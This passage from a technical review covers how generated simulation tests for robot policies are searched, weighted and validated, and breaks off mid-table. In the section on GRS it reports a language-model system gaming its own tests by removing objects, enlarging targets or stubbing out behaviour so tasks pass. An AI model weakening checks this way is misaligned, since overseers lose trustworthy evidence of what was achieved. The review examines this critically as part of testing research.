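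In their experiments with the worst-case approach, an adversary rewarded only for lowering the policy's return built mazes in which walls cut off the goal. In another experiment, the adversary could twist the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the researchers stopped limiting the adversary's strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. An impossible task guarantees a low return however much the policy improves, so this reward gives the adversary no incentive to generate solvable tasks. When the adversary is rewarded for regret instead, it gets no reward for an impossible task, because the reference policy fails as well.

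The PAIRED method trains the reference agent alongside the policy. An adversary builds an environment, both agents try it several times, and the adversary's reward is the reference's best return minus the policy's average. If the return includes a bonus for finishing quickly, this reward favours the easiest task that the policy fails and the reference can do. That suits training, because the policy can probably learn such a task next. In testing, the method tends to find simple failures, which are easier to understand, but it may miss harder ones that matter more to the user.

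Low scores can also come from faults other than impossibility. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines tasks that people submitted to a benchmark for AI agents working at the command line. Submissions rejected as too easy had an average pass rate of 64%. The average was 10% for those rejected as too hard or tied too closely to one solution, 17% for ambiguous ones and 18% for broken ones. A search for low pass rates in this collection would have found both hard tasks and faulty ones.

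### Regret in practice

Regret compares the policy with the best possible one, which is usually unknown, so training methods often estimate it from the policy's own results. These estimates can be poor. In a simulated navigation task, Rutherford and colleagues found that a common estimate correlated slightly with the policy's success rate, $p$, and not at all with $p(1-p)$, so training often returned to tasks the policy had already mastered. They also found that scoring tasks by failure rate, $1-p$, worked well when they chose only from tasks they knew to be solvable, but badly otherwise, because it selected impossible ones.

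Training and testing can need different scoring rules. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) introduces an estimate that gives more weight to difficult tasks. Because the estimate could also give high scores to impossible tasks, the method treats any task the policy has never solved as "approximately unsolvable" and sets its score to zero. This is reasonable for training, where the policy might learn little from such a task anyway, but a failure search that used the same rule would discard every task on which the policy always fails.

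With an independent reference, the search can keep those tasks. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) used regret to test TiZero, a finished policy that plays simulated football. The references were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots. The search starts with random positions of the players and the ball, shifts them slightly, and keeps a new position if the reference outperforms TiZero by more than before. It repeats each comparison four times because the game is partly random.

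A reference doesn't have to be good overall for this to work. The best possible policy $\pi^*$ does at least as well as any reference, so

$$U_\theta(\pi^*) - U_\theta(\pi) \;\ge\; U_\theta(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - U_\theta(\pi).$$

The measured regret is therefore a lower bound on the true regret, apart from sampling error. If a weak bot scores from a position where TiZero doesn't, scoring was possible there. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that a nominally weaker reference outperformed TiZero in about 90% of the positions the search found.

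The search also avoids collecting many copies of one failure. It divides the pitch into 160 cells and keeps the worst position for each combination of ball location and reference. A kitchen version might use the bowl's position and the number of nearby objects. A language model can also propose the tests. In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026), a paper on symbolic planning puzzles, a language model reads a task generator's code, suggests settings for it, and keeps the solvable tasks on which the current policy fails.

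The lower bound holds only if the reference is given the same task as the policy. RoboGen's arm has a suction cup, so if it lifts a bowl, that doesn't show that a gripper with fingers could do the same. Reference solvers in simulation often have access to the exact position of every object. Such a solver could complete the soup task in darkness, and the regret would be high even though no policy that relies on cameras could have succeeded. The solver can use hidden information to find a solution, but someone still has to check that the policy's observations contain enough information to choose it.

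Chance can mislead in a similar way, for example when a sudden disturbance makes the bowl slip. *WhatIf* (2026) describes a learned model that estimates the physical conditions of a failed rollout and looks for an action that would have done better under the same conditions. If it finds none, the regret is zero, and the choice of action didn't cause the failure.

Regret doesn't guard against tests whose goal is wrong. In GenSim's color-ordered-insertion task, the instruction doesn't specify which of the four holes to use, but Wang and colleagues' expert always has this information. A capable policy that picks a hole at random would be right about a quarter of the time. The expert succeeds every time, so the regret is about 0.75, and a search for high regret would favour this faulty test. Maximising regret thus steers the search away from impossible tasks but towards tests in which the solver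 has information missing from the instruction, so high-regret tests still need a separate validity check.

### Finding failures and estimating how often they happen

An effective search for failures will produce a high failure rate. *VLAMotor* (2026), which presents a tool for testing vision-language-action models, reports that 92.33% of the tool's 1,200 generated tests made the models fail. This rate shows how well the tool finds failures, but it is almost no help in estimating how often the same models would fail in a home or factory.

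To estimate that rate, the tester has to know how the tests differ from the situations the robot will meet. Let $p(s)$ be the probability of scene $s$ in deployment (unlike in the table above, where $p$ was a success rate) and $q(s)$ the probability that the generator produces it. If the generator draws $n$ scenes independently, and $y_i$ is 1 when the policy fails in scene $s_i$ and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

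$$\hat{F} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\, y_i .$$

In importance weighting, a scene that the generator produces ten times as often as it occurs in deployment counts for a tenth as much. The method works only if the generator produces, at least occasionally, every kind of scene in which the policy could fail in deployment, because weighting can't make up for a scene that never appears.

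Suppose half of a generator's scenes are cluttered, but only 5% of the scenes in deployment are. The policy fails in 2% of tidy scenes and 30% of cluttered ones. In 1,000 generated scenes, the expected results are:

| | Tidy | Cluttered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated scenes | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Failures | 10 | 150 | 160 (16%) |
| Weight | 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 | 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 | |
| Weighted failures | 19 | 15 | 34 (3.4%) |

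The failure rate is 16% in the generated suite but 3.4% when the results are weighted to match deployment. Clutter accounts for 94% of the failures in the suite but only 44% after weighting, so an engineer who wanted to prevent the most failures in use might start with the tidy rooms. The 3.4% estimate is fairly uncertain, even after 1,000 tests, because the tidy rooms produced only ten failures.

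The same issue affects attempts to find the causes of failure. In RoboLab, Yang and colleagues vary quantities such as the camera's position and the distance to an object, and train a neural network to estimate which values are most associated with success or failure. By Bayes' rule, the estimate depends on both how often the policy fails at each value and how often the tester chose that value. RoboLab's tester sets these quantities directly and can correct for how often each value was tested.

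The correction is much harder with a language-model generator, because nobody can realistically calculate the probability of the final room. Multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each word gives the probability of one description, but many descriptions lead to the same room, and their probabilities would have to be added up. Later stages also change the result, as SceneSmith's rounds of revision and physics repairs do.

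Counting the scenes doesn't solve the problem, because their frequencies depend on the generator's settings. ReGen also tested a simpler method in which a language model listed driving scenarios directly. Raising the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words increased one measure of the scenarios' diversity from 0.41 to 0.78, although real traffic had not changed. Even if the generator's probabilities $q(s)$ were known, $p(s)$ would still have to come from observing the places where the robot will work.

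A practical compromise is to weight broad categories instead of individual scenes. The tester might survey real kitchens, find that 5% are cluttered, and generate a chosen number of each kind, as in the example above. The results for each kind are then weighted by its real frequency. This requires only category frequencies, but it assumes that generated cluttered kitchens are about as difficult as real ones. If the generated "cluttered" kitchens contain only three neatly spaced mugs, the estimate will be wrong even with correct weights.

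When a test finds no failures at all, there is a simple bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of $n$ independent successes in a row is $(1-f)^n$. The largest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result satisfies

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \qquad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

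The bound holds only if the tests are independent draws from the situations the robot will meet, the policy stays the same, and the success check doesn't miss failures. The tester must also decide in advance how many tests to run, and can't drop any after seeing the results. Running one kitchen 300 times gives a bound for that kitchen only. If a filter has removed every task the solver couldn't do, the bound doesn't cover those tasks. A regret search that finds no failures in 300 attempts doesn't justify the bound, because its choice of tests depended on earlier results. The bound also applies only to the simulator, unless other evidence connects it to real robots.

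Search results need a further correction even when nobody uses them to estimate a rate. If a policy had a 90% chance of success in each of 10,000 scenes and made ten attempts per scene, the worst 100 scenes would show an average success rate of about 58% by bad luck alone. Rutherford and colleagues avoid this error in their evaluation, which also uses 10,000 solvable environments with ten attempts each. They rerun the policy in the environments with the worst results and report only the new results. In the hypothetical example, rerunning the worst 100 scenes would bring the average back to about 90%.

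### When training and test sets share a generator

The errors described so far mostly make a policy look worse than it is or cause tests to miss hard cases. Using one generator for both training and testing can make a policy look better than it is. Yang and colleagues point to LIBERO, a popular robot benchmark whose training and test environments are nearly identical. A policy trained on its demonstrations can score well without learning much that would help elsewhere.

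A generator can leak information from training to test scenes even if no scene appears twice. Its kitchens may share the same few microwaves and the same lighting, with bowls usually at the front of the counter. A policy may also learn the generator's mistakes. For example, the instruction for color-ordered-insertion omits information that the demonstrations supply. A policy trained on those demonstrations could pass the same task as a test, which would hide the flaw in the instruction.

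The solver can also leak information between training and testing. If the same planner produces the training demonstrations and filters out tests it cannot solve, the test set will consist of tasks that suit the planner's way of moving, which the policy has learned to copy.

One response is to test on objects that no policy was trained on. Pfaff and colleagues argue that SceneSmith does this by generating new assets on demand. In its rooms, they also ran a policy from earlier work that predates SceneSmith and was not trained on its data. New assets prevent exact repetition, but the generator's recurring patterns remain. If a company trained its policy on last month's SceneSmith rooms, this month's mugs would be new objects, but their style and placement would resemble those in the training data.

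RoboLab avoids this more thoroughly by testing only policies whose robot training data comes from the real world, specifically the DROID demonstrations. Such a policy can't have learned the simulator's quirks from its robot data. But it may fail because the rendered images look unfamiliar, rather than because it can't do the task. The approach also excludes policies trained partly on simulated data, which now include some of the largest. For those, a tester could hold back whole categories of assets and layouts from training, or build the test set with a different generator and solver. A much lower success rate on the second generator's tests would suggest leakage, provided the two test sets were otherwise about equally difficult.

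### What makes the pipelines worth reusing

The main reason to generate test environments rather than build each one by hand is to save time and effort. Yang and colleagues report that RoboLab can produce a scene and task within minutes, while methods that reconstruct a real scene from video take about an hour per scene. RoboLab's pipeline resembles Holodeck's, with an added physics check. If an object moves by more than about 2 centimetres in the simulator, the language model receives a message such as "Object 'apple' fell off 'plate'" and tries again. People still chose the 120 tasks in the accompanying benchmark by hand.

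Generated tasks can also be varied, though how varied depends on the measurement. Wang and colleagues compared the descriptions of 106 RoboGen tasks with those of four hand-built benchmarks. The average similarity was 0.165 for RoboGen and between 0.194 and 0.263 for the benchmarks, where lower means more varied. ReGen made a similar comparison using 46 of RoboGen's manipulation tasks and found them about as varied as RLBench's. Both studies measured wording, and differently worded tasks can still require the same movement. The results suggest that a generator can cover at least as many situations as a hand-built set, but not that it will find more kinds of failure.

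The most distinctive advantage is that each test can come with a readable description. ReGen works backwards from a robot's behaviour to situations that could have caused it. Given a car that stops abruptly, a language model might suggest a pedestrian stepping into the road or a police car approaching with its siren on. The model then adds the objects and properties that each explanation needs, and a program builds the scene. If the policy fails, the engineer knows what was supposed to be happening, which is harder to work out from a list of coordinates. The tests still have to be fair, so ReGen's developers checked that no car or pedestrian in the generated driving tests started so close that a collision was inevitable.

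Testers can also check a readable cause by changing that part of the scenario. In one of ReGen's examples, a car ahead stops with its brake lights on. Changing the scenario so that the lights are broken shows whether a model detects that the car is slowing down or just reacts to the lights. Similarly, if a policy fails the soup test when there is a second bowl on the counter, the tester can remove that bowl, keep everything else the same, and run both versions several times. If the policy still fails just as often, the second bowl was not the cause.

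## How can a policy's failure be told from a faulty test?

A tester has to rule out a faulty test before asking why the policy failed. In the soup test, for example, if the bowl is too wide for the microwave, the policy will fail with or without the second bowl, so the tester learns nothing about the policy by removing it.

### Five causes of a failed rollout

Faulty tests turn up even in widely used benchmarks that people built by hand. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, examined seven benchmarks after noticing something odd: methods that speed up a policy by approximating its calculations sometimes also seemed to raise its success rate. They found 22 bugs, which supply the first three examples in this list of what can make a rollout fail:

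- The task is impossible. In one task from LIBERO-PRO, an extension of the LIBERO benchmark, the program loads a new scene with object positions from an old one. The objects start in mid-air, fall and bounce off the table.
- The instruction doesn't match the goal. In another LIBERO-PRO task, the instruction is to turn on the stove, but the success check requires the stove to be off.
- The success check is wrong. In some RoboCasa kitchen tasks, reloading a saved success can produce a verdict of failure, because the check still uses target positions from a different scene.
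- The simulator produces an artefact, an event that real physics would not allow. For example, a can that the robot has just put in a basket shoots out again.
- The policy makes a mistake, such as dropping the bowl.

A rollout counts as a policy failure only if the test was sound and the policy made a mistake. Crashes and lost connections produce no result, so the tester should repeat those rollouts instead of counting them.

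A mismatched instruction and a wrong check can look the same. In a task from RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, the instruction is to put a shoe on a mat, but the check also requires the toe to point left. The designer could add the direction to the instruction or remove it from the check, and the right choice depends on what the test is for. Chen, Zhou and colleagues changed the check to accept both directions. The original policy's success rate rose from 65% to 74%, while the rate for a faster version, which had copied the direction in the demonstrations, rose only from 68% to 69%. The original policy had looked slightly worse because the check included a requirement that was missing from the instruction.

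### The share of failures that are genuine

How much a few faulty tests matter depends on how good the policy is. Let $v$ be the share of tests that are valid and $f$ the policy's failure rate on valid tests. Out of $N$ tests, $vN$ are valid, and the policy fails $vfN$ of them. Suppose it also fails all $(1-v)N$ invalid tests. The total number of failures is then $(1-v)N + vfN$, and the share that are genuine is

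$$\frac{vf}{1 - v + vf}.$$

RoboGen had 13 scene faults in 155 tasks, so a realistic value for $v$ is about 0.92. The table applies this to three policies that each attempt 1,000 tests, 80 of them faulty. The last column shows how rare faulty tests would have to be for 90% of the failures to be genuine.

| Failure rate on valid tests, $f$ | Genuine failures | All failures | Genuine share | Faulty tests allowed for a 90% share |
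|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 460 | 540 | 85% | 1 in 19 |
| 0.1 | 92 | 172 | 53% | 1 in 91 |
| 0.02 | 18 | 98 | 19% | 1 in 451 |

As the policy improves, genuine failures become fewer but the 80 faulty tests remain, so a test set that works well for a weak policy can be nearly useless for a strong one. If a tester could screen out nine in ten of the faulty tests without losing any valid ones, the share of the best policy's failures that are genuine would rise from 19% to 70%.

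### Why searching makes it worse

The table's figures apply only if the tests are a random sample from the generator. A failure search favours tests that the policy fails consistently, which include impossible tests because the policy fails them every time. Suppose the policy has a 50% chance of failing any valid test, and the search keeps only tests that it fails four times out of four. The search then keeps a valid test with probability $0.5^4$, or about 6%, but keeps every faulty test. With $v = 0.92$, the share of failures that are genuine falls from 85% to 42%. The fall would be smaller if the policy always failed some of the valid tests, but the search would still favour faulty ones.

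A search that creates new tests by altering the best tests it has found adds to the problem by repeating any faults in them. If the bowl doesn't fit in a scene and the search moves the jug, the new scene has the same fault.

Research on driving software indicates how large the effect can be. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, searched for roads on which three lane-keeping systems would leave their lane. They counted a failure as valid only if it also occurred in other simulators. By this standard, 47% of failures were valid when the search used one simulator, compared with 70% when each road was tested in two and the search favoured roads that caused trouble in both.

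These figures compare two kinds of search, so they don't show how a random sample of roads would have done. Agreement between simulators is only indirect evidence, because they can share a fault, and the one that disagrees may be the most realistic. Still, about half of what an ordinary search found depended on the choice of simulator.

### Checks that pass bad rollouts

Some faulty tests produce successes instead. If the policy fails only a share $b$ of the invalid tests, the genuine share of its failures becomes

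$$\frac{vf}{(1-v)\,b + vf}.$$

Suppose a fraction $v = 0.92$ of the tests are valid and the policy fails a fraction $f = 0.1$ of those. If the policy also passes a fraction $b = 0.5$ of the faulty tests, instead of failing them all, the share of its recorded failures that are real rises from 53% to 70%. But the policy then gets credit for half of the faulty tests, possibly without doing the task. A search for failures won't find these cases, because it doesn't return to tests that the policy passes.

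Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, looked for both kinds of error in the success checks of three simulated benchmarks. A phantom success is a pass for a rollout that doesn't follow the instruction, and a silent failure is a fail for one that does. A language-model agent writes down what the instruction requires and, separately, what the code accepts. Where the two differ, the agent builds a situation in the simulator that should expose the difference and runs the original check on it. A second model, which doesn't see the code, then judges from pictures of the scene whether the robot has done the task.

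One check for placing an object on a stand required the object to be within 3 centimetres of the stand horizontally and the gripper to have received a command to open. The agent had the robot hold a computer mouse above the stand and sent the open command. The check passed on the next simulation step, while the mouse was still in the gripper, 21 centimetres above the stand.

The agent proposed 568 such situations for 142 tasks. The check gave the predicted verdict in 183, but the picture review rejected about two thirds of those. After removing duplicates, Song and colleagues had 61 defects in 49 tasks, 40 of them phantom successes and 21 silent failures. Two human annotators confirmed all 61. The rejected proposals show that reading the code isn't enough without also looking at the scene.

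They then repaired the checks and rescored the same rollouts from existing policies. For each benchmark, the table shows the policy with the largest number of changed verdicts.

| Policy and benchmark | Original success rate | Rate with repaired checks | Successes reversed | Failures reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 on RoboTwin 2.0 | 46.2% | 42.3% | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on RoboCasa365 | 38.2% | 34.8% | 12.5% | 2.2% |
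| VPP on RoboDojo | 30.0% | 39.1% | 0% | 13.0% |

About one in eight of VPP's reported failures on RoboDojo were actually completed tasks. The overall rankings on the three benchmarks did not change, but results on single tasks could be badly wrong. In a bell-pressing task, all of π0.5's reported successes were false, because its gripper had stopped above the bell without touching it. Anyone using the reported results to look for that policy's weaknesses would have skipped the task.

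### GRS and the problem of editable tests

People wrote the checks in those benchmarks. When a language model writes the task, it can also write tests for its own code. Zook, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GRS*, describe a system that does this, starting from a photograph of a table with depth information:

1. An image model separates the objects in the photo, and a vision-language model matches each one to an asset.
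2. The vision-language model proposes a task, such as packing all the food into a box, and writes the simulation code.
3. A language model writes unit tests, short programs that check how other code behaves. Here, they run a reference solver, GenSim's scripted expert, and check how it does.
4. If a test fails, a further prompt, called the router, gives a language model the task description and the test results. The model decides whether to repair the simulation or the tests, and the cycle repeats until the tests pass or the system has made ten repairs.

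The router is useful because a test can fail when either the simulation or the test itself is wrong. For example, a test might treat a simulator object as a list when it isn't one. A system that could repair only the simulation would then keep changing correct code.

Zook and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate 30 simulations for each of ten scenes, then measured the solver's average reward. A reward of 1 means the solver achieved every goal.

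| Version of the system | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Text only, no repairs | 0.47 |
| Text and photo, no repairs | 0.49 |
| Tests, with repairs to the simulation only | 0.65 |
| Tests, with the router | 0.71 |

The tests made most of the difference, and the router added a little more. The router also reduced the average number of repairs from 6.89 to 6.33, and 0.52 of those 6.33 were repairs to the tests. These averages exclude simulations that crashed.

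A system that can edit its own tests could also pass by making them easier. The router's prompt encourages this by calling for "the easiest fix to make to reduce the number of failing tests". One of the published tests requires only that the solver attempt to pick something up and put it down, so the test would pass even if the object slipped out of the gripper. In at least one case, it was paired with a stricter test that required the full reward.

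Zook and colleagues' observations largely support the objection, but the model weakened the test mostly by changing the simulation rather than the unit tests. When the solver could not finish a task, the model often removed objects, allowed more time or enlarged the target area. In rare cases, it rewrote the reward function or the solver. Sometimes it replaced part of the simulation with a stand-in that bypassed the behaviour under test. Keeping the unit tests fixed would not have prevented any of these changes.

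The rewards in the table can't show whether the repairs improved the code or made the tasks easier, because the solver earns them by meeting whatever goals remain. Making a test task easier also changes what a pass means, because a policy that can pack three items into a large box may be unable to pack seven into a small one.

One remedy is to fix the goal before any repairs begin, as Qin and colleagues did in EmbodiedSmith. *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule in AgenticTask, a system that creates variations of RoboCasa's kitchen tasks. If a task about putting a cup in the sink doesn't work, the agent can try another cup or another kitchen, but it can't change the destination. Repairs under this rule saved 97.2% of the initial candidates and took slightly longer than just drawing a new variation,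 which saved 96.5%. Repair seems to add little here, so a tester loses almost nothing by restricting it.

*RoboWits* (2026) describes a benchmark that also keeps the success check fixed while a language model changes the objects in a task. All variations of a task share one check, so people had to verify only 30 checks for 200 tasks.

If the fixed goal is wrong, feedback from automatic checks may not reveal it. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a paper on simulated factory work, four language models each wrote three evaluations of a task about moving a storage box. Automatic verification accepted 6 of the 12 at first, and all 12 after the models revised them using its feedback. But the revised evaluations still misclassified all 21 pairs of recordings that the original ones had misclassified.

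### What a reference solver can prove

If a reference solver completes a task, the task is possible for that robot from that starting state. Failure is much weaker evidence. In AgenticTask, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra attempted the generated tasks and completed about 38% of them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues attributed the failures to the following causes, as shares of all the tasks it attempted:

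| Apparent cause | Single-skill tasks | Multi-skill tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's planning, grasping or recovery | 12% | 26% | 38% |
| Software interruptions | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| The design of the task | 0% | 12% | 12% |

By this diagnosis, the task was at fault in about one-fifth of the failures. A filter that treated every failure as proof of an impossible task would have been wrong about the other four-fifths. Even the design faults are only suspected, because an object that looks too wide for the gripper may have a handle that the robot can grasp.

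In a separate inspection of 400 generated tasks, Wang, Zhou and colleagues found an uninterrupted successful rollout for only 35, of which 34 were single-skill tasks and one was multi-skill. They labelled the other 365 "unresolved", which is more accurate than "impossible". For 127 of the 249 multi-skill tasks, the main obstacle was that the checking software could not yet handle their goals or actions.

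A solver's success is also weak evidence that the success check is correct. RoboTwin 2.0 uses a starting scene for evaluation only if its scripted expert passes the check there, yet Song and colleagues found defects in 25 of its 50 tasks. The expert always finishes a task the same way, so its runs don't test the check on half-finished attempts or on different but equally good solutions, and a learned policy may produce either.

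Human operators can supply both. *HandsOn* (2026) describes a benchmark for robot hands in which every new task begins with at least 20 trial episodes controlled by people. These include successes, failures, time-outs and borderline cases. Reviewers watch all of them, and the task enters the benchmark only if its labels agree with the physical evidence at least 98% of the time. If the check later reports a success that the final state doesn't support, the team withdraws the task, repairs it and repeats the trial.

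People have completed each of the benchmark's 50 core tasks, so a policy's low score on them can't be the result of impossible tasks. Failures could still have causes other than the policy. Having people complete the tasks also takes far more labour than generating them.

### Can a model judge the test or the rollout?

Language models could reduce that labour. In RoboLab, Yang and colleagues had the model o1 compare the instruction with the success check in 812 generated tasks. It compared them on six points, including whether they referred to the same objects and whether words such as "all" and "any" meant the same thing in both. This comparison needs no simulation, and it could catch a missing colour or a reversed stove switch. But o1 had also generated the tasks, so it may have repeated the same mistakes when checking them.

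In *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed judging the pictures too. They applied their framework to three pipelines that generate robot tasks, GenSim, RoboGen and BBSEA. A scene alignment score, out of 5, measures how well the picture of the scene fits the task description and the real world. A completion score, out of 10, comes from showing a vision-language model eight images from the rollout. In one task, the robot had to put a stick into a green bin but left it lying on top. The scene scored 4.00 because the right objects were there, but completion scored 2.40.

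RoboGen's tasks scored high on completion but low on scene alignment, because objects often collided when the simulator loaded them, leaving the scene cluttered. GenSim had the opposite result. Chen, Xu and colleagues attribute its low completion scores partly to the judge's difficulty interpreting images taken from directly above the table. A tester who relied on these scores would have blamed GenSim's robot for low scores that were partly due to the camera angle.

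The paper's abstract describes the scores as highly consistent with human evaluations, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The comparison covered ten tasks and measured agreement as the correlation between the model's scores and people's scores, divided by the average difference between them. For scene alignment, this measure ranged from −1.64 to 1.14, depending on the judge and the pipeline. Methods that combined GPT-4 with a captioning model did fairly well on RoboGen's tasks and poorly on GenSim's. For completion, only GPT-4V came reasonably close to human judgment.

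The ratio is also hard to interpret. A judge with a correlation of 0.8 and an average difference of 2 points gets the same ratio as one with a correlation of 0.2 and an average difference of half a point, though the first would be much better at ranking tasks. Human ratings are an uncertain standard too, given how much GenSim's three reviewers disagreed.

The framework also measures the variety of a pipeline's tasks and how well a policy trained on them handles changes. Policies trained on RoboGen's tasks never succeeded in new variations, partly because all the training rollouts for a task started from the same state. But these measures describe a whole collection of tasks, so they can't help decide whether one failed test was fair.

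A larger study, *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), tested how well 13 models could judge whether a robot had succeeded at its task, using 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, and guessing gives 0.5. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where the outcome can depend on whether two parts are touching. Newer models may do better, but a camera often can't show contact clearly.

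The models also tended to predict success when the evidence was ambiguous. Longer reasoning didn't correct this, though cropping the image to the part that determined the outcome helped slightly. A failure search that used such a judge would therefore miss many real failures. A tester who has the simulator's record of positions and contact forces can judge success from that record and use the model only as a second check.

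### When the simulator throws the can

Even a correct check on a sensible task can give the wrong result if the simulated physics is wrong. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) audits such cases in five simulated benchmarks. In its main example, a policy called LingBot-VA puts a can in a basket and lets go. Within one 4-millisecond simulation step, the can's speed rises from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot isn't touching it. The can flies out, and the benchmark records a failure. A video shows the can flying but not what launched it, because this happens between two frames.

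The cause was a fixed threshold in the physics engine, PhysX, which made its distance calculation treat some very small triangles in the basket's thin wall as if they had no area. PhysX therefore typically calculated that the can and the wall overlapped by 21.5 millimetres when they were about 15 millimetres apart. It then separated them within a single 4-millisecond step. Moving 21.5 millimetres in that time requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second, close to the typical jump of 4.4 metres per second that the researchers measured.

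To find these events, Zhou and colleagues built SimuGuard, a tool that records every simulation step. It flags an object that starts moving quickly after a contact when neither gravity nor the robot accounts for the speed. It can then use the recorded control signals to replay the episode exactly, or replay it with one physical setting changed just before the suspicious event. Because the runs are identical up to that point, any difference in outcome is due to the changed setting.

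LingBot-VA failed 44 times on five tasks that involve putting objects into thin-walled containers, and 40 of those failures contained an artefact. RoboTwin's scripted expert had the same problem. In the can task, the benchmark had skipped 22 starting scenes because the expert failed there. An artefact occurred in 16 of them, and the expert passed 13 when the researchers limited how fast PhysX could push objects apart. The benchmark had therefore removed feasible tests by discarding scenes that the expert failed.

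A failed episode can contain an artefact that didn't cause the failure, so the right correction isn't obvious. LingBot-VA succeeded in 216 of 260 episodes on the five tasks. Artefacts appeared in 40 of the failures and 19 of the successes. When Zhou and colleagues replayed these 59 episodes with the speed limit, 21 of the failures became successes and 10 of the successes became failures. Some of those 10 successes had been lucky, since a can that flies out of the basket may fall back in.

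| Treatment of the 59 episodes | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reported results | 216 / 260 | 83.1% |
| Use the results of the replays | (216 + 21 − 10) / 260 | 87.3% |
| Leave the episodes out | (216 − 19) / (260 − 59) | 98.0% |

A replay repeats the recorded actions, so the policy can't respond to the changed physics, and leaving episodes out assumes that the remaining ones are as difficult as those removed. Repairing the engine is better when possible. With a smaller threshold in PhysX, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new rollouts, up from 89, and none contained an artefact. Its success rate on 39 other tasks hardly changed, so the repair had not made everything easier.

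The effect of artefacts also depends on the policy, much as the formula for the genuine share predicts. Across all 50 RoboTwin tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded 90.8% of the time, and 52 of its 190 failures contained an artefact. On RoboLab, the policy GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 8.8% of episodes, and excluding episodes with artefacts raised this to 9.1%. The benchmarks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a policy that rarely gets an object into its container will seldom reach the point where the simulator can throw the object out.

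Some artefacts do no harm. In LIBERO, 650 of 2,000 saved starting states had objects partly inside the floor or the table. The simulator pushed them out before the policy began to act, and the policy that Zhou and colleagues tested did about as well from these states as from the others.

People still need to review flagged events. Engineers who did so for the can task agreed that 37 of 40 were physically implausible, but on RoboLab and RoboDojo they agreed with fewer than a third of the flags. A tester who automatically blamed the test for every flagged failure there would mostly have been excusing the policy's own mistakes.

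### Confirming one reported failure

These methods can be combined into a procedure for a single case. Suppose the soup test reports that a policy failed to put the bowl in the microwave. The tester could proceed as follows:

1. Replay the recording from its starting state. If the result changes, some part of the test is missing from the saved files or varies by chance. The saved files must include the success check's own targets, which some RoboCasa tasks fail to restore.
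2. Run the test with the robot standing still. The bowl should stay where it is, and the check should report failure from beginning to end. *HolidayFactory 1.0* includes an idle check of this kind, which costs little because it needs no policy.
3. Show the instruction and several camera views to a person who hasn't seen the code or the verdict. If this person thinks the robot has done the task, the instruction or the check is probably wrong.
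4. Search the record of the rollout for sudden movements that neither the robot nor gravity explains. If there is one, replay the rollout with a single physical setting changed from just before that moment.
5. Have a reference solver attempt the task with the same robot, starting state and success check. If it fails, have a person control the robot. The person should see only the instruction and the policy's own camera images, so that a success also shows that the policy had enough information.
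6. Run the policy again from the same state, perhaps ten times. If it fails once, the first result may have been bad luck in a task it can usually do. If it fails every time and the person succeeds, the test has found a consistent weakness.

The order puts quick steps before slow ones where possible. Watching every rollout would be slow, and just recording video increased the running time on RoboTwin by about 85%. Chen, Zhou and colleagues instead plotted each object's path against the region that the check accepts, and watched a video only when the plot looked wrong. Such a plot could show that the bowl had stopped a centimetre short of the target, or that it had been inside the microwave all along.

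If the test passes every step, the policy's failure is genuine as far as anyone can tell within the simulator. If neither the solver nor the person can do the task, the result stays unresolved. If the test is faulty, the repaired version needs a new name, because the old result belongs to a different test. The tester should then look at every other test that uses the same template, asset or check, because generators reuse their code and one wrong line can cause dozens of reported failures.

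## What have generated tests found when used to look for failures?

Few groups have used generated environments to look for failures, and even fewer have checked whether the failures they found were genuine. The published attempts differ in what they vary, from whole houses to the shape of a single plug. They also start from policies of very different quality, so comparing their failure rates reveals little.

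### Telling a good policy from a worse one

A useful set of tests should at least distinguish a policy from one known to be worse. Pfaff and colleagues checked whether the test pipeline they built around SceneSmith could do this. They wrote four one-sentence tasks: moving a fruit from a bowl to a plate, a Coke can from a shelf to a table, a cup from the floor to the sink, and a water bottle from the kitchen to the living room.

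A language model infers from each sentence which rooms and objects must exist, what must not be true at the start (the fruit can't already be on the plate), and what can vary. It then writes scene prompts that differ in style, objects and placement. Pfaff and colleagues generated 25 scenes per task.

The policy Pfaff and colleagues tested was a planner, not a trained network. A vision-language model reduces the instruction to a goal such as "on" or "inside" and a ranked list of suitable objects. For each object, the planner receives the 3D points on the object's surface, samples grasps until one is clear of obstacles, and plans a path for a robot arm on a mobile base. It keeps trying until it succeeds or runs out of time. To make a worse version, the researchers removed the limits on the gripper's speed and acceleration, along with the extra clearance around it while it carries something.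 The arm was then more likely to drop the object or knock it against the furniture.

| Task (25 scenes each) | Standard policy | Degraded policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit to plate | 3 | 3 |
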